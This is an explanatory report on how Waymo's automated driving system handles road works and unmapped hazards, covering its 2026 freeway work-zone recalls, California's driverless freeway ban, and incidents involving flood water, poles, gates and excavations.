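# How well Waymo-style driving systems handle road works and obstacles that are not on their maps

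## How a mapped driving system deals with a road that has changed

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat in more than a dozen American metropolitan areas. By August 2026 they had driven more than 200 million driverless miles. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving, with no human driver on call in the car. Waymo's ADS uses a high-definition map (HD map), which the company makes in advance and which gives the position of lanes, kerbs, signs and signals to within centimetres.

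Roads change faster than these maps do. Crews close lanes overnight, furniture falls off trucks, and rain floods underpasses. An unmapped hazard is anything on or around the road that matters for driving but is not in the map the car is using. Waymo's cars encounter road works day and night, mostly on city streets. On freeways in 2026, they repeatedly drove into closed work zones (stretches of construction or maintenance behind temporary signs, cones, barrels or barriers). This led to a recall in June and a California ban on driverless freeway driving in November.

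### The parts of the system

The vehicle senses its surroundings with lidar, cameras and radar. Lidar scans with laser beams and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points that gives the shape and distance of objects. Cameras capture colour and text, so the software can tell a red light from a green one and read signs. Radar measures distance and speed, and keeps working in heavy rain, fog or dust. Waymo also fits microphones, which often pick up a siren before the emergency vehicle comes into view (Waymo, 2026).

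Waymo runs two generations of this equipment. Its Jaguar I-PACE cars use the fifth. The sixth began driverless trips in February 2026. Electrek reports that it has 13 cameras and four lidars, down from 29 and five, and Waymo (2024) gives its range as up to 500 metres. The June recall covered 3,871 systems, all fifth-generation, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator.

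According to Waymo (2020), staff map a new area by driving sensor-equipped cars down each street, software turns the lidar data into a map with speed limits, lane lines and signals, and the company tests the map before the fleet uses it. The map includes some details that would be hard to sense from the car, such as a stop sign facing a vehicle on a side road. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the map as "another input", comparable to a sensor or a memory, that frees the onboard computer to deal with whatever is new, such as a sudden detour. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes that some rivals call HD maps unnecessary.

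Engineers traditionally split the driving software into stages. Perception turns sensor readings into objects and road features, prediction estimates where other road users will go, and the planner chooses the car's path and speed. Waymo used to build many specialised models for this work, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights, but has since merged them into a few large learned models.

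Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the main parts of its driving system. A "sensor fusion encoder" combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and identifies objects quickly. A slower vision-language model, which handles both images and text and which Waymo trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lane past it is physically clear, this model can indicate that the car should turn round. Both components feed a "world decoder", which predicts how other road users will move, produces an HD map from the same inputs and generates a path for the car. The full-size models are too big to run in a vehicle, so Waymo uses them to train smaller ones that can.

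A separate onboard check then tests each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and blocks those that fail. This check distinguishes Waymo's system from a pure end-to-end model, a single learned model that goes from sensor data to a driving path without separately built perception and planning stages. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing such models. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. All of this is Waymo's account of its own product, written partly to set it apart from competitors. Neither of the company's two posts gives a figure for how often the check rejects a path or how often the slower model makes a difference at road works.

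Every ADS also has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its maker means it to drive. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004 (Tier 2)* (2026), sent to California's Public Utilities Commission, defines the ODD as a bounded area on a map that includes freeways, city streets and rural roads, at every speed limit, at every hour of the day and in all rain and fog. It explicitly excludes only widespread snow or ice on the road. Because work zones are not excluded, the system is supposed to handle a coned-off lane, although Waymo reserves the right to keep its cars away from certain roads or hours when it sees fit.

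The last part is remote assistance, in which human staff answer queries from the car or suggest a path but do not steer it directly.

### A lane closed overnight

Suppose a crew closes the right-hand lane of a three-lane road at 10 p.m. The workers put up a warning sign, then a slanting row of cones that pushes traffic to the left, then a straight row along the edge of the work. To give them room, the temporary channel (the path the cones leave open) runs half a lane over the painted line. An ADS car arrives at midnight. Its map still shows three open lanes, and its route uses the one on the right.

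The sensors have to detect the sign and the cones early enough for the car to respond. Cones are low, a truck in front can hide them, and passing cars knock some over. Waymo (2023) said that it prepares its system for situations including cones in "all colors and sizes" and closures without the proper signs, and that its work on construction sites was not finished. On a fast road there is little time. At 65 miles an hour a car covers 500 metres, the maximum range of the newest sensors, in about 17 seconds, and the car will normally be much closer than that before its software recognises something as small as a cone.

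The system then has to interpret the cones. A human driver treats a row of cones as a barrier, even though the gaps may be wide enough for a car. Software that stored each cone as a separate small obstacle would find the gap passable and the lane behind it empty. According to the recall filing, seven Waymo cars entered freeway lanes with active construction on 18 May 2026 "by driving between cones designating lane closure".

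An older case shows the difference between detection and understanding more clearly. *Waymo Peforms Embarrassingly In Construction Cone Situation* (brad, 2021), a blog post, discusses a video of a Waymo car that had trouble with traffic cones. According to the post, the map was correct and the software located every cone correctly, but it could not determine what the cones were for. The software detected this failure, and the car requested help. Waymo said the remote operator then gave the wrong instructions, and the car twice drove off just as a rescue driver arrived to take over.

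The system must then let its sensor data override the map. In Waymo's 2020 account, the car compares its sensor data with the onboard map, identifies the difference and adjusts. Engineers find it hard to judge how much evidence this should take. If the software gives the map too much weight, the car keeps planning to use a closed right-hand lane until it is a few metres from the cones. With too little weight on the map, it abandons a usable lane because a contractor has left some cones on the verge. Detecting outdated maps has become a research problem in its own right.

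With the right-hand lane ruled out, the planner needs a path through the temporary channel. *Capability spotlight*, from the driverless truck company Aurora, breaks passing a closed right lane into nine steps, including slowing to the temporary limit, finding a gap in the next lane, moving over, keeping clear of workers and stray cones, and moving back afterwards. Many of these steps concern other traffic. In the example the car must also straddle a painted line, which would normally be wrong. The onboard check on traffic law must also account for the closure. If it used the old layout, it could reject the correct path and approve the one between the cones, which breaks no physical limit.

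A planner can also make mistakes when perception has worked correctly. The recall filing attributes the freeway events to failure to recognise the construction zone "and/or" "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". A planner with the wrong priorities enters a closed lane to avoid a hazard it ranks as worse, and more training pictures of cones would not fix that.

If no path is good enough, the car can slow, stop or send a request to remote assistance. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a nearly identical case, in which a car approaches an unusual arrangement of cones and may contact an agent to confirm which lane the cones are meant to close. The agent sees live camera views and a 3D picture of the scene, and can rewind the recording. The agent may mark a lane as closed, name a lane to use or, in the most complex scenes, propose a path. The ADS evaluates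 the reply and can reject it.

In a February 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo said that the average wait for an answer from remote assistance is "a matter of seconds" and that the ADS resolves most of its questions before anyone replies. A few seconds hardly matter on a side street, where the car can wait, but at 65 miles an hour a car travels 290 metres in ten seconds. Waymo does not design remote assistance to avoid collisions and leaves braking and swerving to the ADS.

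Stopping is also easier in town than on a freeway. Under California's rules, a vehicle whose system fails resorts to a "minimal risk condition", a low-risk state that typically means pulling over. But there may be no shoulder to pull onto beside a row of cones. Kodiak, another maker of driverless trucks, observes that staff can rescue a stuck robotaxi fairly easily and send other cars by another route, whereas a highway truck has to be able to get through. A robotaxi on a freeway is in much the same position as the truck. Kodiak's approach is to follow the lane markings when the map is out of date. That should help where a crew has repainted the road, but less where cones run across the old paint.

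Remote agents can also give wrong advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from an agent. Waymo says the ADS can reject an agent's suggestion. That gives some protection against a path that would hit something, but less against a wrong answer to a question the software could not resolve itself, such as what a row of cones means.

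The agents also do not watch the cars. About 70 are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), and they respond only to requests. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one will not send a request. Nobody outside the companies knows how often the cars do send requests. All seven operators that Senator Markey's staff questioned declined to give the figure. An onlooker who sees a Waymo car get through a work zone smoothly cannot tell whether a person helped.

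### Unmapped and unfamiliar

A learned model can also have difficulty with a scene that is unlike its training data, whether or not the scene matches the map. Such a scene is called out-of-distribution (OOD). A sofa on a freeway is both unmapped and rare, so it may well be OOD. A delivery van standing in the lane is also unmapped, but any driving model's training data includes thousands of them. A mapped place can also be unusual. In the Fashion District of Los Angeles, hundreds of mannequins stand outside the shops, and while mapping the area Waymo identified them as objects its software might mistake for pedestrians waiting to cross.

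Cones are common in training data, but this row, with two cones missing and the slant beginning on a bend, may be unlike anything in it. A high score at detecting cones is therefore weak evidence of how a system will behave at a closure. The remedies also differ. A more recent map lets the system anticipate the closure but doesn't help a model identify a sofa. Training on more pictures of debris may help with the sofa, but it doesn't correct the lane on the map.

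Unmapped hazards also differ in what they require the system to work out, and it helps to sort them into four kinds.

| Kind of hazard | Examples | What the system has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Changed layout | A coned-off lane, a closed ramp, a temporary channel across the painted lines | Where traffic may now drive |
| Unexpected object | A sofa, a ladder, fallen cargo, an animal | Whether to brake, steer round it or drive over it |
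| Changed surface | Flood water, a hole, wet concrete | Whether the road ahead will carry the car |
| Temporary human direction | A police officer's hand signals, a flagger (a road worker who directs traffic) with a sign | Who has authority, and what the gesture means |

A single work zone can have cones that shift the lanes, a plank lying in the shifted lane, wet new concrete, and a flagger waving traffic through a red light. These test different parts of the driving system. Handling an unexpected object depends largely on perception. Flood water is harder to perceive correctly because the sensors detect its flat surface but not its depth. To interpret human directions, Waymo uses its vision-language model, which supplies hints about, for example, what an officer's signals mean at the site of a collision. Waymo acknowledges that such models are too slow for real-time control and, on their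 own, have weak spatial awareness.

### How news of a closure reaches the car

Someone knew about the closure in the example before the first cone was put out. If the fleet had received that information in time, the car could have changed lanes a mile earlier or taken another street.

Road agencies publish some of this knowledge in machine-readable work-zone data feeds. The common format in the United States is the Work Zone Data Exchange, an open specification that the federal Department of Transportation supports and that agencies adopt voluntarily. An entry gives a location, start and end times and, where the agency has the detail, the state of each lane. It can also show whether anyone has verified the times and positions, since they may come from a plan drawn up weeks before. Crews start late, finish early and move their cones to suit the traffic. Burst water mains and crashes cause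 unplanned lane closures, and small jobs may never reach the agency's database. Even a timely and accurate entry does not normally give the position of each cone, so the car still has to find the temporary path itself.

Waymo said in 2020 that a car that detects a changed road can reroute and share the change with the operations centre and the rest of the fleet in real time. Waymo adds lasting changes, such as a new crosswalk, to the map, in some cases after a member of the mapping team has checked the data. With this sort of sharing, brad argued, a car should be the first to meet a closure that the city has not logged only about once in a million miles, "if things are done right". That number is a guess, and even if it is right, this would happen about four times a week across Waymo's fleet, which drives more than four million miles a week.

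A car can share a road change with other cars only if it recognises the change. If it drives through a closure without detecting it, the next car gets no warning from it and may make the same mistake, because both run the same software. Some of the closures that Waymo cars entered in 2026 were planned. Waymo's remedy included operational changes to "better identify" such zones beforehand, though the filing does not specify what data this relies on.

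Waymo now also gives road authorities information about one kind of change, potholes. *Partnering with Waze to help cities patch their potholes* (2026) announced a pilot in which Waymo's cars detect potholes and the company passes the locations to cities and state transport departments through a free platform run by the navigation app Waze.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Developers can test how their software handles road works before it meets them on the road. An open-loop test scores the path the software proposes for a recorded scene, but that path doesn't change what happens next in the recording. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but doesn't react to the car. In a closed-loop test, the system drives a simulated or real car, and its actions affect what happens next. If it brakes too late for a slanting row of cones, the car drives into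 them and the traffic behind has to react.

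## Waymo cars in closed freeway work zones, April to November 2026

Waymo's cars drove on California highways for years before the company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. By autumn 2026, the freeway service ran in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo has restricted freeway driving three times since the launch, in April, May and November 2026, each time after its cars had driven into closed lanes.

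### Phoenix in April and the Bay Area in May

The fullest account is in the recall report that Waymo filed with NHTSA in June and amended on 2 July. Its chronology starts with six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into pre-planned freeway work zones. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April, and it restricted freeway driving until the company had "operational mitigations" in place. Waymo says only that these included improved awareness of freeway closures and an improved response to them.

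Waymo's cars mishandled closed ramps six times. These should be among the easier closures to handle, because their hours are set in advance, a sign marks them, and a car that correctly interprets the sign can take another street. Five of the six errors happened on one day, which is less surprising than it sounds, since a car that misses a closure cannot alert the others.

On 18 May, four weeks after the committee's first meeting, seven cars in the Bay Area entered lanes where crews were working. Waymo said the cones closed off "the adjacent lane", so these cars apparently crossed sideways from an open lane into the closed one, unlike the Phoenix cars. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, "considering these and other events". The mention of other events means the chronology's thirteen entries may be incomplete.

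On 19 May, a passenger, Elliot Slade, posted a recording of his ride that is mostly audio. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces the post, in which Slade wrote that the car "blasted through cones", swerved around huge trucks and sped away from the police. He told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it approached a merge where all the lanes seemed to come together.

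Slade could not know why the car behaved as it did, and a frightened passenger might think a car was fleeing when it was only keeping to freeway speed. Waymo's report supports parts of his story. It describes cars driving "at speed" through construction, and the remedy includes a better response to emergency vehicles inside work zones, which suggests that a police car was involved. His remark about the merge may also help explain the cause.

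### Two faults joined by "and/or"

Waymo described two faults, joined with "and/or". Setting the wrong priorities among hazards is a planner fault, and failing to recognise the construction zone is a perception fault. A simple model shows how they differ.

Suppose the software has to choose between staying in its lane and moving into the lane beside it, which may be closed. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to that lane being closed, and *W* the penalty the planner attaches to entering a closed lane. Let *q* be the probability that staying put leads to a collision, for instance with a truck merging from the other side, and *H* the penalty for that. The car moves into the closed lane when

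*p* × *W* < *q* × *H*

If *H* is 100 and *q* is 0.2, the penalty for staying is 20. The planning fault occurs when *W* is only 10, because 10 is less than 20 and the car therefore enters the closed lane even when it is certain that the lane is closed.

With *W* raised to 30, the car stays out as long as it estimates more than a two-thirds chance that the lane is closed. But if it has barely detected the cones and puts *p* at 0.05, the expected penalty for entering is only 1.5, and it goes in. This is the perception fault. Engineers could try to compensate by raising *W* further, but it would have to exceed 400. Even at 400, the car would choose a certain collision, with a penalty of 100, over crossing a row of cones that it estimated had a 30 per cent chance of marking a closure, with an expected penalty of 120.

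Some cases involve both problems. With *p* at 0.5 and *W* at 30, the expected penalty for entering is 15 and the car goes in. Either a more confident reading of the cones or a heavier penalty would have kept it out, so "and/or" may accurately describe a single event. Waymo's planner is largely learned and may not contain numbers like these in any readable form, but it still has to make the trade-off.

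The model also shows why a flat rule against entering closed lanes would be a poor fix. If a truck really is about to hit the car, an empty lane behind cones is the best place to go. Waymo's word "inappropriately" implies that the company did not consider the May entries justified escapes. It has not said what the "other freeway hazards" were.

The report is fairly clear about Phoenix, where Waymo wrote that the cars "did not recognize" the ramp signs. Waymo gave the "and/or" explanation for all seven Bay Area cars together, without saying how many had each fault. It left the form's field for the cause of the defect empty in both the version NHTSA dated 17 June and the July amendment. Waymo presumably knows more, because it has the cars' recordings and can replay them.

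Slade's merge fits the planning fault, in which the planner moves away from converging traffic into what looks like free space. It fits the perception fault about as well, because cones are harder to interpret where several lanes narrow at once. A cone-detection test would reveal little about this failure if most of the seven entries were planning errors, but would be much more relevant if most were perception errors.

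### The June remedy

Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall on 8 June. The company reported the recall to the regulator on 12 June. It told the press about "an area of improvement" in a statement printed in *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*. The recall covered all 3,871 fifth-generation systems because only they could then drive on freeways without a human in the car.

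NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter to Waymo dated 17 June, still described the remedy as under development. According to Waymo's later amendment, the company had begun installing the new software on 16 June, 29 days after the Bay Area entries. Every car capable of driverless operation had it by 29 June. The first version of the recall report described the remedy in a couple of general sentences, while the amendment lists six changes.

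| Change | When it acts | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Better recognition of freeway work zones | Before the car enters | The car's own sensors and models |
| Work zones ranked above other freeway hazards | Before the car enters | Recognition of the zone |
| Lower speed | When the car detects that it may be in a work zone | At least a suspicion |
| Better response to emergency vehicles | When the car detects that it may be in a work zone | At least a suspicion, and recognition of the vehicle |
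| Better identification of planned closures | Before the car gets near | Information from outside the car |
| More remote assistance | After the car has entered | A signal to staff that something is wrong |

Only better recognition directly concerns generalisation, a learned model's ability to handle scenes that were not in its training data. Even then, the effect on generalisation depends largely on how Waymo improved recognition, and the company has not said what it did. A model retrained on recordings of the thirteen entries might handle those ramps and that stretch of Bay Area freeway but still fail at the next unusual layout. Training on many different closures, real and simulated, would be more likely to help it handle new ones.

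The new ranking addresses the planning fault. It should also work in any other work zone that the car recognises, but it doesn't help when the car fails to recognise one.

Lower speed may be the most dependable of the remedy's six parts, because the system can slow the car without being certain that a work zone is ahead. Waymo does not give the reduced speed, but slowing from 65 to 45 miles an hour cuts a car's braking distance and the energy of any impact by about half. This makes entering a closed work zone less dangerous, but other parts of the remedy are meant to keep the car out.

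Better identification of planned closures adds them to the system's prior knowledge, as the map does with kerbs and traffic lights, so the car can avoid a closure without having to recognise it. This would have suited Phoenix, where the work zones were planned, and it is quick to introduce because it doesn't require retraining a model. But it cannot help with a lane that a crew closes after a crash, and it does not make the car better at reading cones. Waymo introduced measures of this general kind after the April events, but its cars still entered closed work zones in May. Its report does not mention whether those measures applied in the Bay Area.

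Remote assistance comes last in the sequence. The agents respond only to requests, so it probably helps only when the car has already detected a possible problem.

The six changes provide fewer independent safeguards than their number suggests. The new ranking, the lower speed, the response to emergency vehicles and probably the remote assistance all depend on the car at least partly recognising the work zone. If the car does not recognise the zone at all, the only remaining protection is outside information about planned closures.

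### The return to freeways

According to the amended report, Waymo "began to resume freeway operations" on 25 June, but press accounts of the return came a month later. Holt (2026) reported it on 29 July in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, and on 30 July Barmann expected the cars back on Bay Area freeways "in the coming days". These dates are compatible if Waymo resumed freeway driving in stages, with the Bay Area among the later places. The region where seven cars had driven through the cones would then have had about three months of renewed service before the trouble in November.

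Waymo filed a second freeway recall, numbered 26E086, on 19 November, after its cars had again entered closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the recall documents that there were eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo said that none of them caused a collision or an injury.

Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that on 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's driverless-car permits, singled out this incident among those from this period.

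On 6 November Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", in the words of the recall report quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, according to the same report, three cars entered freeway lanes that crews had coned off for construction.

It is not clear whether the DMV's three cars are the same three as in the recall report. The Burlingame cars may be among the eight incidents up to 6 November, which would make 9 November a separate event. Or the DMV and Waymo may have dated the same event differently, since both describe three cars and an active work zone. According to the dates in the recall report, the more formal record, the latest fix lasted three days.

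That fix, as worded, may not make the cars any better at recognising closed lanes, because a car can reduce its exposure to them by staying away.

The June recall report lists thirteen entries into closed work zones over 38 days, from 11 April to 18 May, and the November report lists eleven over 40 days. These similar counts are a poor guide to whether the June remedy worked, because they depend on how many closures the cars met and how likely the cars were to enter each one, and neither figure is public. Waymo had a bigger fleet in the autumn and may have been driving many more freeway miles. If so, the chance of a car entering a closure could have fallen a long way while the number of entries stayed about the same.

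The failure rate can't be calculated without knowing how many freeway closures the cars came up to in those 40 days. If they met 100, they failed at about one in nine, and if they met 10,000, at about one in 900. A human driver who went through the cones at one closure in nine would soon lose their licence. One in 900 is harder to judge without a comparable figure for people, who also drive into work zones.

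Changes that steer cars away from closures make the comparison even less reliable, because they reduce the number of entries without improving the driving. The recall reports also do not describe how Waymo finds out about entries. The company may learn of some only from a passenger, a road crew or the police, so the true number could be higher.

The November entries do show that the software Waymo finished installing on 29 June did not stop its cars from driving into coned-off freeway lanes.

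### The police traffic break

The incident that drew the most attention happened on 6 November, when California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break without cones on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, patrol cars slow down across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. A Waymo car tried to pass. Rivers reports that it drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way, and Potter describes footage in which an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down.

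A traffic break is an unmapped hazard that moves, lasts a few minutes and appears in no schedule of closures, so outside information cannot help. The car has to infer from the patrol cars' movements that it must not overtake them, even if the lane or shoulder beside them is clear. The planner may again have treated a slow vehicle as an obstacle to pass.

Waymo designed its June remedy to address the May events. It included a better response to emergency vehicles, but only for a car that detects it may be in a construction zone. Accounts of the I-280 incident, the next encounter with police on a freeway, mention no construction. If there was none, that part of the remedy would not have applied.

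### California's order and the second recall

The DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit on 11 November, and the decision became public on 17 November. In its statement, the department called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the company's cars kept entering active construction zones where workers, vehicles and equipment were present. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesman, told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that the latest incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed the events of 18 May.

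The argument is that people work behind the cones and that the failure happened again after Waymo had applied a fix, so it holds even if no one was hurt. For a regulator, the repetition is probably worse than the original failure, because it makes Waymo's next assurance that it has solved the problem harder to believe.

Waymo replied that the encounters on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions and, in a statement that Potter reports, called them "largely isolated incidents". The absence of collisions is good news, but a couple of dozen entries is a small sample for predicting that the next one will be harmless. "Isolated" may fairly describe the rate. Waymo could show that by publishing how many closures its cars pass correctly, but it has not done so in either recall.

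The restriction covers driverless testing as well as the taxi service, according to Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. It stays in force until Waymo "demonstrates to the Department" that it has taken effective corrective action. The evidence must cover construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). This requirement is broader than the June recall and would include a traffic break without roadworks. The DMV has not publicly specified a failure rate for Waymo to meet or a date for a decision, so it is unclear what evidence would be enough.

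The order applies only in California, but Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets "to evaluate our performance". Its cars still carry passengers on surface streets, including in California.

Waymo filed the second freeway recall two days after the ban became public. On the same day it filed another recall, over how its cars respond to officers directing traffic at intersections, and it had finished the software update for that problem on 6 November. It was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes and attributed the cars' entries into them to "unusual circumstances", according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Coned-off freeway lanes are common, so the unusual circumstances must involve the details of these closures or the traffic around them, and Waymo has not described either.

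The new recall is broader than the one in June, covering 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems, apparently the whole fleet. Wilkins links the October and November incidents to both generations. If that is right, the newer, longer-range sensors did not fix the problem, and the weakness is more likely in the software that interprets their data.

Waymo's explanation also seems to have changed. Wilkins quotes the report's description of the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. The quote doesn't include "and/or" or any other freeway hazards. This may mean that the June update corrected the planner's priorities but left the recognition fault in place. But "failing to avoid" could also cover a planning error, and a short phrase in a recall report is weak evidence of how a driving system works internally.

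Rivers reported that, as of 30 November, Waymo's remedy was to keep its driverless cars off freeways altogether. This shrinks the ODD. It will prevent driverless cars from entering more closed freeway work zones for as long as it lasts, but it does not improve how the software handles closures. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. If the company counts every closure these cars meet and every time the specialist has to take over, the tests could supply the figure missing from both recall reports.

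## Incidents with flood water, gates, poles, debris and excavations

Four of the recalls that Waymo filed between February 2024 and May 2026 concern physical hazards in the car's path: a towed pickup truck, a utility pole, gates and chains, and flood water. Waymo left the form's cause field blank in all four, as it did in the June 2026 freeway recall. Any explanation therefore has to come from the defect descriptions, which are precise about the pole and the pickup but vaguer about the gates and chains and the flood water.

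### Flood water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) reports that the car detected "potentially untraversable" water and continued at reduced speed. The flood then washed it into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026).

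The recall covered 3,791 systems of both the fifth and sixth generations. Waymo said that on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects flood water. Slowing down is sensible for a puddle but inadequate for water deep enough to float the car. Waymo does not explain why the software responded this way. A car that stops on a fast road may be hit from behind, so the planner may have been balancing that risk against the risk from the water. That would explain why the defect is limited to faster roads.

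Waymo applied an interim remedy the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. These measures do not require the car to judge water any better. The recall report's chronology begins on 20 April, but *Waymo to resume service in San Antonio after two flooding incidents*, a post on the blog *Off the Kuff*, quotes a news report of another empty Waymo car stranded in flood water in the city about two weeks earlier.

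On 20 May, a month after the restrictions came in, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the rush hour. Waymo said that one car needed recovery and that the flood "temporarily waylaid" a handful of others. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) gives the account of Rachael Knudsen, a newspaper videographer who was riding in one that got stuck three times. The car first pulled over into a flooded church car park. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed and stood there for five to ten minutes. Finally, under a bridge, it took the right-hand lane, where the water was deeper, while cars in the left-hand lane were getting through easily.

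The second of these stops does not match the defect in the recall, because a car with that defect slows down when it detects water. Either the software did not detect the water or it estimated that the water was shallow, and Waymo has not said which. At the bridge, the software could have used the other cars to estimate the depth, as a human driver who cannot see the bottom does by watching which lane the traffic is getting through.

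Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026) reports that the Atlanta car encountered the flood water before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert, and that Waymo was still working on software updates. Weather alerts, like lists of planned closures, cover only events that someone has already announced. Waymo did not answer when the Atlanta newspaper asked how a car would respond to flooding from a burst water main. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that the company suspended service in six cities after that week's storms.

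### A pole and a pickup truck

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car on its way to a passenger in Phoenix pulled over in an alley and hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph. Wessling (2024), in *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole*, reports that the poles stood at road level, with no kerb, and that yellow stripes marked the path for vehicles.

The recall covered 672 cars. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo lists four conditions that all had to hold for a collision:

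- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else nearby would have made the car keep clear.

Waymo does not define the damage score, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting the object would do. So the car had detected the pole but badly misjudged it, giving it a low score that would suit a plastic bag.

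The list also shows that a good map can hide a fault in perception. Most poles stand behind a kerb, and the mapped kerb keeps the car away from them whatever score they get. A fleet could pass poles safely for years without anyone noticing that some of the scores were wrong. The fault matters when the map shows no such edge, which is normal for unmapped hazards.

To correct both problems, Waymo updated the software between 29 May and 3 June and, by 6 June, had given every car a map with hard edges beside such poles. The map update helps cars avoid permanent objects that Waymo has surveyed, but only the software update can help with a pole that has just fallen across the road.

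On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving along the centre turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards at an angle so that part of the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

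Waymo recalled 444 cars and had updated them all by 12 January 2024. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) reports that the software wrongly predicted how the pickup would move because the two vehicles persistently pointed in different directions. Vehicles usually move in the direction they point, so the software may have predicted that the pickup would do the same and drive out of the way.

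Waymo called the configuration "exceptionally rare", and it probably is. The two collisions involved the same tow truck, so they are weak evidence against this.

### Gates and chains

The gate recall involved many more collisions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists seven with gates or chains between December 2022 and April 2024, and nine more with similar barriers between February and December 2024, none of which caused an injury. The recall covered 1,212 cars. Waymo attributes the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded, but doesn't say how many had each cause. The collisions may well include both faults, since a chain across a driveway is thin and easy to miss, while the harder part with a large closed gate is working out whether it will open.

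Waymo's remedy was a software release that reached the whole fleet between 7 November and 26 December 2024. Waymo says the release "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions but gives no rate from before or after. At least one more occurred in July 2025, when a Waymo car in Los Angeles stopped for a closed barrier arm at the entrance to a car park, then moved forward at 2 mph and hit it. This account comes from *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), Platform Aeronaut's online copy of a report that Waymo had to file under NHTSA's standing order on crashes. The car had evidently detected the arm, since it stopped for it.

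When Waymo filed the gate recall in May 2025, NHTSA had been investigating its cars for a year. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) opened the investigation, citing 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes. A month later, in its *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), NHTSA told Waymo that several of the collisions were with "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". It also asked how Waymo limits the effect of signs, cones and other traffic control devices that people have moved since the company mapped the area.

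NHTSA's concerns included unauthorised driving in construction zones from the start. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that the agency closed the case in July 2025, citing its analysis of the data and two recalls, over the pole and the gates. Neither recall dealt with construction zones. Nine months after the case closed, Waymo cars drove past the ramp-closure signs in Phoenix.

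In November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into Waymo's remedy for another recall. The remedy, a software update from late 2025, should have made the cars wait for stopped school buses. Most of the violations came after Waymo had reported the update as installed, according to Claims Journal.

### Holes in city streets

Waymo reported two nearly identical crashes in Phoenix, 22 months apart. In October 2023 a car preparing to turn left entered a lane under construction, and its front wheel dropped off the edge where a crew had removed the road. Platform Aeronaut gives the speed as 8 mph. NHTSA included this crash in its list when it opened its investigation.

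In August 2025, another car was following a line of orange pylons when it came to a parked construction truck with a flashing left arrow. The car moved to the left of the pylons and followed the path they marked, and its front left wheel went over a section of missing pavement at 13 mph, according to Platform Aeronaut. Both cars needed a tow.

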